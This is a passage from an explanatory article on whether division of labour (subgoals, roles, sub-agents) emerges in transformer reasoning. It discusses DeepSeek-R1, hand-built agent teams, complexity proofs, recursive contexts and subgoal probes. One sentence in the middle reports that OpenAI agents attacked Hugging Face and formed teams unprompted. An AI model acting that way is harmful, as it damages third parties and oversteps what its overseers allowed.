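# Can sub-agents, subgoals and roles emerge from a transformer's chain of thought instead of being designed by hand?

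## What the question asks, and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that extends text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of mostly human writing (pretraining), then train it further, often by rewarding correct answers to problems. When such a model works through a problem in writing, the text often shows a division of labour, such as a big task broken into smaller ones or a proposal followed by an objection. Software developers also build division of labour by hand, running several copies of a model as a team and giving each a job. The question is whether training produces that structure by itself or whether people have to design it. The answer depends in good part on what "sub-agent" and "by itself" mean, and explaining either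 term requires some technical background.

### One stream of text

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a digit or two. It produces one token at a time, adding each to the end of the sequence and reading the longer sequence to produce the next. Whatever the model can read at that moment is its context. When a model reasons in writing, all of its reasoning is therefore in one token stream, and work that two people could have done side by side is serialised, with one piece written after the other.

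At each token, a transformer's attention operation weighs the earlier tokens by relevance and brings in information from them, so token 5,000 can depend on a number that appeared at token 12. The network also keeps a running list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list, computes something and adds the result back, and the final state of the list determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect information in the residual stream, or add a chosen vector to it and see how the model's writing changes. Most evidence about what a model computes, as opposed to what it writes, comes from these kinds of experiments.

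A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning trace is a recorded example of one. At first, users got models to write a chain of thought with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train models to do so.

### The Countdown puzzle

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle that researchers like for experiments on reasoning, because it takes search and planning but little mathematical knowledge. The player gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. In an example from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, the target is 32, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 5 ways of bracketing and 64 choices of operations, which makes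 7,680 expressions, many of them equivalent. A conventional program can try them all in an instant. A model that writes out its attempts in words has reason to be choosier, and its stream might run like this:

> 32 is 8 × 4, so keep the 4 and try to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. 30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 3 = 8. So (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Check: 25, 30, 3 and 4 each appear once.

The 8 is a subgoal. It is no part of the puzzle as given, and the model pursues it for a few steps only because it serves the 32. Gandhi and colleagues define subgoal setting as breaking a complex problem into manageable steps, and they recognise it in a trace by text that proposes an intermediate step to aim at. (The 8 comes from working backwards from the target, which they count as a separate behaviour, backward chaining.)

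In the same example, 25 + 3 + 4 also equals 32 but leaves out the 30, so a model that stops there has failed. If it instead counts the numbers and starts again, it has done something that looks like a checker's work, although no one gave it that role.

### Rewarding only the answer

An outcome reward is a training signal that scores the final result and ignores the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known demonstration of its use for reasoning. The researchers trained a pretrained model further, without worked examples of reasoning, and named the result R1-Zero. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the output followed a simple format, with the reasoning first and the answer second. The researchers did not constrain the content of the reasoning because they hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit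 what the model explores. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training method compares a model with itself. For each question the model makes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the puzzle above reach 32 and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the decision to aim for 8. Training can distinguish the two only over many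 groups, because the detour also appears in failed attempts, where it is made less likely. When all the attempts succeed, or none does, every score is zero and the attempts provide no training signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

### A team built by hand

A hand-designed team is largely a set of prompts. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in such teams, prints the prompts for a team of four agents that work in a fixed order. The Planner gets the question and must write a short step-by-step plan without a final answer. The Critic gets the question and the plan, and writes feedback. The Refiner gets the question, the plan and the feedback, and writes an improved plan. The Solver gets the question and the improved plan, is warned that the plan may contain irrelevant or incorrect content, and answers the question.

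One model can fill all four roles. A copy becomes the Critic because of its instructions and its place in the sequence. In the Countdown example, the Planner might suggest starting from 25 and adding to reach 32, and the Critic might object that the 30 must also be used. The Solver would receive only what the Refiner kept of that objection. The Critic also runs when the plan is fine, and the Solver cannot return the problem to the Planner when it gets stuck.

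Teams in commercial use more often have a planner, an executor (the worker) and sometimes a verifier. These roles affect performance even though people invented them. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, kept a planner–executor structure fixed and varied which model filled each role. On software repair tasks, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 beat a cost-matched mixture of the two single-model teams by 44 percentage points. When the two models swapped roles, they scored 8 points below the mixture.

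Some hand-built systems are less rigid. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which code written in advance determines the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. The orchestrator-workers pattern falls between the two, because a central model chooses the subtasks at run time, but a developer has already decided that there will be a central model and that it will delegate.

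A single model reasoning alone is simpler. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one in which one model instance does all the perception, planning and action in a single sequential loop. A system that uses tools or criticizes its own work still counts as single-agent. The model can use the whole history at each step, whereas members of a team have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it.

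A team has one advantage that has nothing to do with teamwork, which is that it runs more copies. The usual way to allow for this is to compare it with best-of-N: run N independent attempts and count a success if any one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With p at 20%, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 59% for four attempts and 97% for sixteen. This baseline is hard to beat, and *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the test of whether a swarm of agents is worth having at all. It's also slightly generous, because it assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is right, which is trivial in Countdown but often isn't elsewhere. The formula also holds only for one problem at a time. If p averages 20% across a set of problems, it may still be zero for some of them, and more attempts won't help with those.

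### Three things "a sub-agent emerged" can mean

The claim may concern only the text: (a) the trace reads as if several people had written it. One stretch contains the proposal 25 + 3 + 4, another an objection that the 30 is missing, and a third an attempt at multiplication. These are voices, all produced by one network from one context. Evidence for them is a division of the trace that independent readers agree on and that doesn't result merely from the trace being long. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, had a second language model attribute each token to a voice, and tested that judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Such agreement establishes only how a text reads, since the dialogue in a novel would also pass. Testing whether the voices help the model reach correct answers takes an intervention: suppressing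 or strengthening them and measuring whether accuracy changes.

A different claim, (b), is that the network's activations hold a state that represents a subgoal, is separable from the final goal, and guides the model's behaviour over many steps. For the Countdown stream, a probe would have to find the 8 in the residual stream while the model is still writing about 30 and 25, and keep finding it until the model reaches 8 or gives up. That would only show a correlation. It would be more convincing if a researcher overwrote the 8 with a 2 and the model started looking for ways to make 2 from 25, 30 and 3 (such as 30 − 25 − 3) while its representation of the target stayed at 32. The model's written words are poor evidence for or against (b), because a model can write "first we need 8" and then solve the puzzle some other way, or aim for 8 without mentioning it.

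In the literal sense, (c), a sub-agent is a separate process that has its own context and that the model chose to start. In Countdown, the model would hand over "make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" to a fresh copy that never sees the 32. The separate process is easy to observe, since the harness, the code around the model, logs every call. It is harder to show that the model chose to start it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Anthropic's Claude Research product, whose prompt named the roles of particular sub-agents and set how many to start. Its logs would show many sub-agents but would be very weak evidence of what the model had learned to do. There would be evidence of choice if the model were free not to delegate, if its decisions about when, what and how often to delegate depended on the task, and if its habits had changed in training without instructions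 to that effect. Developers have trained orchestrators with this in mind.

Some systems fit none of the three neatly. In *s³*, for example, several copies of a model work at once, each with a private context, and can exchange messages at any time. Jha and colleagues assigned no roles and found that complementary ones appeared. But the harness starts the copies, and a shared prompt suggests useful kinds of message, so only the team's organisation emerges.

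### Absent from the data, or latent in it

The word "emerge" also needs care, because human writing already contains many examples of divided work. Proofs proceed by lemmas, textbooks pose questions and then answer them, and forum users point out what others have missed. A model that has learned to predict such text can already produce these patterns. If training with an outcome reward then makes them frequent, it has selected a latent structure. It would be a much stronger result if training produced a way of dividing work that appears nowhere in the data.

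Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". DeepSeek's run, for example, used 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. A habit that the starting model shows once in a hundred attempts would appear about 53,000 times, which is enough for training to reinforce. A habit it shows once in a hundred million attempts would very probably never appear. Training can still produce new habits in stages, by making one habit common enough for a variation on it to appear. Researchers can look for a habit's origins by sampling the model heavily before reinforcement learning and by searching the pretraining text, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they counted subgoal setting and three other behaviours in 200,000 mathematical documents.

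Designers can also introduce structure through training, which is less obvious than a prompt. Before the released model DeepSeek-R1 underwent reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's researchers collected thousands of examples with a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process" for it to imitate. R1-Zero had no examples to imitate, so conversation-like traces from R1 are weaker evidence of emergence than the same traces from R1-Zero would be. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and divided themselves into teams without being prompted to. Training may have contributed to this, because OpenAI now sometimes trains its models among other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach objectives together.

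### The bitter-lesson argument

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the general case for expecting learned structure to win in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He writes that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and methods that used more computation for search and learning overtook theirs. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover structure, and he lists "multiple agents" among the ideas about the contents of minds that they should leave out. By this argument, a planner prompt or a fixed order of speakers in a team of agents is also built-in human knowledge. Epoch AI compares hard-coded roles to "let's think step by step", a prompt that training made unnecessary. Noam Brown, who works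 on reasoning and multi-agent systems at OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a 2025 interview with Latent Space, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that engineers had built elaborate systems that called a model many times to get reasoning out of it, and that reasoning models then did the job without them. He expects today's harnesses to be "washed away by scale" in time as well. Jha and colleagues call hand-designed organisations "fixed guesses" and conclude that designers should not install even a leader, because training should lead the team to appoint one where a task goes best with one agent in charge.

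## Why one token stream can carry the work of several agents

The bitter-lesson argument assumes that a single token stream can hold the work of several agents. If it couldn't, training could not produce a team within one. A single stream can hold this work because agents built from language models communicate in text, and one document can hold text from several writers as long as a reader can tell the parts apart and find the right one. A transformer uses attention to find the right part.

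### Interleaving a team in one stream

An agent's state is mostly the text in its context: its instructions, the messages it has received and whatever it has written so far. To serialise a team, one writes all of that text into a single sequence, in the order in which the agents would have produced it, and labels each piece. For the Countdown puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, the stream might run like this:

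> Plan 1: 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. Objection to plan 1: the 30 is unused. Plan 2: keep the 4 and make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Work on plan 2: 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8.

The next few tokens should be "8 × 4". To produce them, the model has to use three facts: plan 2 is the current plan, it set the 4 aside, and the latest result is 8. Attention has several heads that work in parallel, and each matches a query from the current token against a key at every earlier one. One head can find the most recent plan label, another the number that the plan set aside, and another the last result. The rest of the layer combines what the heads retrieve. The plan doesn't have to be sent to the part of the stream that carries it out, because attention can retrieve it from the earlier tokens.

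*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attention head can copy the content of the unique earlier position that meets a condition, or average over all the positions that meet it. A voice's private state is then the set of tokens that carry its label. This state stays private only if the weights keep the other voices from using it, since every later token can attend to it.

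In *Group Think* (2025), several agents work on one query and take turns writing single tokens, rather than whole messages, in one sequence. Each new token can attend to everything that any agent has written so far, so one agent can react to another's half-finished sentence. This single-sequence version needs no change to the architecture.

One set of weights can also hold the skills of different agents. A proof in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) starts from two transformers, one that makes decisions and one that executes them, and combines them into a single network. A special symbol in the prompt is all that switches the network from making decisions to executing them, though the construction runs the two jobs as separate calls.

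### What written steps add to a transformer's power

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of sequential computation before it writes each token. Writing intermediate tokens lets it do more. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how much this extends what a transformer can compute, depending on how many intermediate tokens it may write for an input of length n.

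| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class of fixed-depth parallel circuits |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

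The general statement behind the table, with t(n) for the number of intermediate tokens, is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left side means that a transformer can imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing t(n) tokens. The tilde on the right hides logarithmic factors. The proof uses the token stream as memory. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that moves along it. Each token records only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The transformer never writes out the tape itself, so to read a symbol, it uses attention to add up all past moves, which gives the head's current position. It then finds the most recent token at which the head was at that position and retrieves the symbol written there.

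A team of agents and its harness together form a program. If that program runs in polynomial time, some transformer can reproduce the whole run in one token stream of polynomial length, although that stream may be far longer than the messages the agents exchanged.

The result assumes that the network's numeric precision grows with the logarithm of the length. For the left side, attention must also be "saturated", meaning each head divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions and gives the others none. A token must not attend to itself, and the network needs a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation step. The claim that written steps add power also rests on conjectures in complexity theory, chiefly that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that nearly all results place transformers without a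 chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unbounded chain of thought lets them simulate any Turing machine.

The tasks that Feng and colleagues analyse are closer to Countdown. One is evaluating an arithmetic expression modulo a prime, which lets each number fit in one token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answer directly for expressions of every length. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can do it with five layers of five heads each, and its width need not grow with the expression. Each step does one operation and copies the rest, so (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 becomes (5 + 3) × 4, then 8 × 4, then 32. Every token the model writes is fed back in as input, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

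The same argument extends to dynamic programming, which splits a problem into subproblems and solves them in an order where each needs only a few earlier answers. The token stream lists the subproblems with their answers, and attention retrieves the ones needed for the next subproblem. This is close to a general proof that one stream can hold a divided task, but it assumes that a small network can compute which subproblem comes next, and someone must already have worked out the order. In the experiments, three-layer transformers became almost perfect on four tasks after training on a million examples of each, with every step written out in a format the researchers had devised. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

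### Learning is easier when someone supplies the steps

A proof that suitable weights exist says little about how hard they are to learn. Merrill and Sabharwal are explicit that their constructions do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, take up the learning side. They study in-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed and the model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. Each example contains the input, the intermediate results and the answer. The learner fits a separate function to each of the k steps and then chains them together. The number of examples it needs is

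$$N(\epsilon, \delta) = \max_{i} N_i(\epsilon / c_k,\ \delta / k)$$

Here N_i is the number of examples that step i would need by itself, ε is the tolerated error, δ is the tolerated chance of failure, and c_k is a constant that depends on the number of steps, k. The formula takes a maximum rather than a sum because every worked example shows every step, so the same examples cover all the steps. This reduces the difficulty of the whole task to that of its hardest step. However, the theorem treats k as fixed, and errors can compound as the chain gets longer, exponentially in the worst case.

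Both effects appear in a test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to infer a sequence of simple arithmetic operations on two integers from ten examples and apply it to a new input. With two operations, it succeeded 92% of the time when the examples showed the middle result and 35% of the time when they left it out. With eight operations and every intermediate result shown, it succeeded 56% of the time, more often than with two operations and the middle result hidden.

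The parity task shows how much of a solution a decomposition can reveal. The task is to determine whether a secret subset of ten bits contains an odd number of 1s. With four bits in the subset, GPT-4o scored 54%, close to guessing, when its examples showed only inputs and answers, and 94% when they also included an intermediate step. The researchers had written that step by copying the relevant bits and setting all the others to zero. Comparing a few examples shows which positions are always zero, so the step practically reveals the subset, and finding the subset was most of the problem. When all ten bits mattered, the intermediate step just repeated the input, and accuracy was 50% with it and 51% without.

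People decide how to divide the task in all of these results. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer simulates a Turing machine that someone has already programmed, Feng and colleagues define the format of the steps, and Yang and colleagues put the intermediate results in the examples. None of the proofs covers a model that has to discover a useful division itself.

*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) shows that a transformer can compute each step of a calculation reliably without having a plan for the whole sequence. Yin and Wang trained small transformers on short fragments of longer chains of calculation, mixed with irrelevant items, and tested them on complete chains. When given a correct path so far, the models reliably computed the next value. Without examples in the prompt, they almost never produced the right sequence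 of steps, which is not surprising because the complete order had never appeared in training. One worked example improved this sharply because it showed the order to follow.

A supplied decomposition can still fail if it doesn't break up the hardest step. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to combine facts and tested them on entities for which they had seen only the individual facts. On chains of lookups, such as from a person to an employer to a city, written steps raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. When the task was to find the one entity that meets several conditions, the models got 84% to 93% of the intermediate steps right but at most 7% of the answers. This fits the hardest-step theorem, because the written steps made everything easy except finding the entity that met all the conditions.

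### A separate context for each subproblem

The alternative to one growing stream is to solve each subproblem in its own context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduces this to two operations, call and return, which are a minimal version of how larger systems start sub-agents and collect their results. In Countdown, the model might call "make 8 from 25, 30 and 3". The harness pauses the parent context and opens a new one that contains only those words. The same network tries a few combinations there and returns "30 − 25 + 3". The harness then discards the attempts, appends the expression to the parent context and resumes it. A child context can make calls too, so the paused contexts form a stack.

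If calls can nest without limit, contexts of length S are enough for computations that take time exponential in S. A single stream that keeps everything would need an exponentially longer context for the same problems. Nesting reduces how much the model must see at once, but the total number of tokens can still be enormous. With a fixed number of levels, recursive models are no more powerful than a single context whose model periodically replaces its old text with a summary. By this measure, an orchestrator whose sub-agents cannot start sub-agents of their own is no more powerful than one agent that summarises well. For a given context length and depth of nesting, a more elaborate harness does not help either. These results concern what is possible as problems grow, and a shallow team may still be cheaper or more accurate in practice.

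Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers to decide who wins Go positions on a 4 × 4 board. The single-stream model needed up to 16,356 tokens in view, while the recursive model never needed more than 54. On new positions, the recursive model reproduced the correct search 91.8% of the time, against 73.4% for the single-stream model. On searches longer than those in training, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, against 1.0%. An exact solver wrote the training traces, including every decision about when to make a recursive call, so the models learned to follow a decomposition they were given rather than invent their own.

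Complete isolation was also too strict for another of their tasks, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The researchers added the original problem to the start of every context and kept each subtask's wording in the parent context, so that the returned answer could be matched to its subtask.

### What the separate contexts save

Each token attends to itself and to every earlier token, so a stream of n tokens involves about n²/2 pairs. Suppose a task has ten subtasks that take 2,000 tokens each. In one stream, that makes 20,000 tokens and

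$$\frac{20{,}000^2}{2} = 200 \text{ million pairs}$$

In ten separate contexts, it makes

$$10 \times \frac{2{,}000^2}{2} = 20 \text{ million pairs}$$

If each of the ten subtasks returns 100 tokens, the parent's context holds another 1,000 tokens, which adds only half a million token pairs. The saving is about tenfold, and in general roughly equals the number of subtasks.

Separate contexts reduce only the computation for attention. The rest of the network does the same work for every token regardless of its position, and the number of tokens barely changes. The example also assumes that sub-agents need no background information. If each one must first read 2,000 tokens of background, the separate contexts involve 80 million token pairs, compared with 242 million for a single stream that contains the background once. At about 6,300 tokens of background, separate contexts no longer reduce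 the number of pairs, unless the harness stores the processed background and reuses it.

Splitting work across separate contexts also loses information, as passing messages does in any team. Here the parent receives 1,000 of the 20,000 tokens that the subtasks produced, and the seventh subtask can use a detail from the third only if the third's 100-token answer included it and the parent passed it on. How short these messages can be before the team fails depends on the task.

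### What isolation does to learning

Isolation may also change what a model learns. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using models that evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is 6 modulo 10, and adding 1 gives 7. They recorded each evaluation as a series of calls and returns, then trained two six-layer transformers on the same records to predict the same next tokens. One transformer read the whole trace so far, while the other read only the active context and so could not see, while working on double(2), that a squaring would follow.

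Yang and colleagues prove that a model given the full trace can, in principle, do whatever the isolated model can. It can identify which calls are still open, reconstruct the active context and then apply the same rule as the isolated model. This takes a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. Theirs is the most direct formal result showing that one stream can carry the work of a hierarchy of sub-agents. On test expressions like those in training, the single-stream model caught up with the isolated model once it had enough data.

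On longer traces it did not. The longest training traces had about 595 tokens, and accuracy depended on how far the test traces exceeded that length:

| Test trace, relative to the training limit | One stream | Isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

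With ten possible answers, guessing would score about 10%. The isolated model performed worse only when some of its individual contexts also became longer than any in training.

To find out what the single-stream model had learned instead, the researchers planted shortcuts. In one experiment, a value returned deep inside the trace always equalled the final answer during training but no longer did at test time. The single-stream model had learned to copy this value: its accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted value. The isolated model, which could not see the value when it produced the answer, scored 87.3%.

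They also prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable under one condition. Suppose a rule that reads the whole trace fits the training data and is simpler (has a shorter description) than any rule that fits from the active contexts alone. Then it answers some subproblem correctly inside a training trace but gets it wrong when the subproblem appears by itself. If the rule gave the same answers in both settings, it would itself work from the active contexts alone and be simpler than the simplest such rule, which is impossible. A real training run may not find the simplest rule, but the planted shortcuts suggest that it often prefers the simpler one.

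Yang and colleagues also call their conclusion a bitter lesson, but it runs against Sutton's, because the general model could represent the right rule and yet training produced that rule only with a restriction that people had built in. Their evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on expressions whose subproblems never depend on their surroundings, which is the ideal case for isolation. That isn't enough to infer that large models with varied training need the same restriction. Even if a transformer can provably express a team, though, the experiment shows that training may not produce one. The single-stream model had the capacity to keep the subproblems apart, and its training traces marked every call and return, but it still learned to copy an answer from the wrong place.

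## How subgoals form inside a network that only predicts the next step

In the experiments with recursive models, every training trace marked where a subproblem began and ended, but most data contain no such marks. A recording of someone's actions shows what they did but not what they were trying to reach, so a network that learns to predict the next action gets no direct information about goals. It may still need to infer them to predict well. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this idea at Google, using simulated agents whose subgoals the researchers knew but left out of the data.

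### Learning from agents with hidden subgoals

The simpler of the two environments is a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7. An agent moves one cell at a time and must step on certain colours in a set order. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The colours come in four fixed pairs (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7), and each subgoal is to visit one pair. Each of the 16 training tasks combines three subgoals in sequence, such as 0–1, then 4–5, then 2–3. The layout changes at random in every episode, so memorising routes doesn't help.

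In the harder environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant crosses a 4 × 4 grid with four colours, each of which is a subgoal. Each action sets the torques of the ant's eight joints, so reaching one colour takes a long series of actions.

Kobayashi and colleagues recorded expert agents that followed computed shortest paths on the grid and used a controller trained by reinforcement learning for the ant. The recordings contain observations and actions, but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. The researchers then trained networks from scratch to predict each next action and, as an auxiliary task, the next observation. The grid network was a six-layer transformer. The ant network was a state-space model, a recurrent design that carries a running summary from step to step instead of using attention, so only the grid results are about transformers.

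### Reading the subgoal and then changing it

Tracking the hidden subgoal helps with this task because the best prediction averages over the subgoals g that the agent might have:

$$p(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \sum_g p(a_t \mid g, \text{history})\, p(g \mid \text{history})$$

Suppose the moves so far make pair 0–1 four times as likely as pair 2–3 and rule out the other pairs. If the first pair requires a move left and the second a move up, the network should assign 80% probability to left and 20% to up. To do this, it needs some equivalent of the last factor, which is how likely each subgoal is, given the moves so far.

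Linear probes found such a belief in the grid transformer. Each probe took the residual stream at one moment and gave a probability for each of the four subgoals. Early in a journey there is little evidence of the agent's subgoal, because the first moves towards one colour are often also moves towards another. As the agent went on, the probability concentrated on the correct subgoal. Accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing. That is far from perfect, but the probe had to name a subgoal at every step, including those where the agent's moves had not yet revealed its destination.

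Language models form similar beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover a model's belief about the hidden process behind a sequence, and that control probes with shuffled or random beliefs don't explain the result. But the models' outputs reflected this information only imperfectly.

To find out whether the subgoal could control behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the trained network and inserted a linear controller between two of its layers. At each step, the controller changes the residual stream e as follows:

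$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Here e holds 256 numbers, and each subgoal has its own 256 × 256 matrix U. On the grid, the researchers restricted U to rank 16, so specifying it takes 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536. A common way to steer a model is to add the same vector at every step. The change Ue instead depends on e, so one matrix can send the ant toward the blue cell whether the cell is to its left or its right. Using subgoal labels, the researchers trained each matrix to make the frozen network predict the actions of agents heading for that subgoal.

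The researchers then switched the controllers on in orders the networks had never seen. The grid test has six subgoals, twice as many as any training task: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3. None of its five transitions occurs in the training tasks. For example, 0–1 is followed only by 4–5 or 6–7 in training. The ant's test, colours 0 to 3 in order, also contains only new transitions. With the correct controller active at each stage, the networks completed these tasks at a high rate without retraining.

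The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could read the subgoal from there through the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network uses several layers to turn a subgoal into a particular movement. A controller near the output comes after most of those layers, so its single matrix would have to calculate the movement itself.

### A second network that finds the subgoals

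Up to this point, the researchers had supplied the subgoal labels, their order and when to switch between them. They then removed the labels and attached a second network, the metacontroller, to the frozen first one. The metacontroller reads the residual stream at mid-depth and produces the controller matrices itself. Like the first network, it trained on unlabelled recordings, but these had to be cleaner, with the experts acting as close to optimally as possible.

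The metacontroller uses a code z of only eight numbers. At each step an encoder proposes a new code z̃, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how far the proposal replaces the old code:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

A decoder turns the code z into the matrix U. While β is 0, the same matrix applies at every step, and the frozen network keeps heading for the same place. When β is 1, a new code replaces the current one.

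During training the encoder sees the whole recording, including what the agent did later. Otherwise it couldn't tell at the start whether an agent was heading for red or for green. But an encoder that sees the future could also smuggle every later action through the code, so the training loss puts a price on information:

$$L = \sum_t \left[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\right]$$

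The first term falls as the action predictions improve. The second, weighted by α, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution of proposals departs from standard random noise, which carries no information. When β is 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can leave it as noise and incur no penalty. The encoder can therefore keep the penalty low by sending information only when the subgoal changes.

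The trained switch stayed near 0 and jumped to nearly 1 when the agent took up a new subgoal, although the researchers had added no penalty for frequent switching. The codes had recognisable meanings, such as "go to blue", but a code taken from another run gave only modest control. When the researchers injected one at step 30 of a new ant run, the ant reached the intended colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without it. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

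Freezing the first network was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, with the same architecture, data and loss, training could also change the activations that the metacontroller read. The metacontroller then usually switched once at the start and never again, so it no longer divided the task into subgoals. This is good evidence that next-action prediction had already organised the frozen network's activations around subgoals, and that the metacontroller detected this structure rather than creating it.

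### Reinforcement learning over subgoals

In the final experiment, a policy had to learn the long test tasks from a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning (a variant of DeepSeek's method) on the pretrained network explores one action at a time, and at first only about one attempt in a million succeeds. With 1,024 attempts per batch, about one batch in a thousand would contain a success, and the others would provide no training signal.

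Kobayashi and colleagues instead use "internal RL", which explores by trying different codes. It keeps the pretrained network, decoder and switch fixed, and replaces the encoder with a small policy that sees only the past. The policy chooses a code, the frozen network acts on it until β crosses a threshold, and the policy then chooses again. This reduces an episode of up to 100 moves to about six decisions. If every code stood for exactly one of the four subgoals and worked reliably, random choices would give the right order once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts on average. Real codes are noisier, so this is a rough guide to how much smaller the search becomes.

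The experiments also included three alternatives. One forces a new code at every step, and another uses a metacontroller trained jointly with the first network. The third, CompILE, is an earlier method that also divides unlabelled demonstrations into segments, but it works from the raw observations.

| Method | What it chooses | Success on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | A code, kept until the switch | High in both environments |
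| Internal RL with forced switching | A new code at every step | High at first, but training failed to build on it |
| Internal RL after joint training | A code, kept until the switch | Stayed close to zero |
| CompILE | A code learned from raw observations | Stayed close to zero |
| Token-level RL | A single action | About one in a million at first, and no learning |

None of the four alternatives learned the tasks within a million episodes. The curves show medians over 30 runs. The ant's success rates are relative to its expert, which completed the test task 70% of the time.

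The policy forced to switch codes at every step did succeed at times early on, but it failed because training had no good way to identify which choices had produced those successes. With a new code at every step, a single reward has to be credited to as many choices as there are steps. Keeping each code for longer reduces the number of choices.

Kobayashi and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument for the case of one code per episode. Training could adjust the code through its effect on the individual actions, or it could treat the choice of code as the action. The learning signals, leaving out a factor that both share, are

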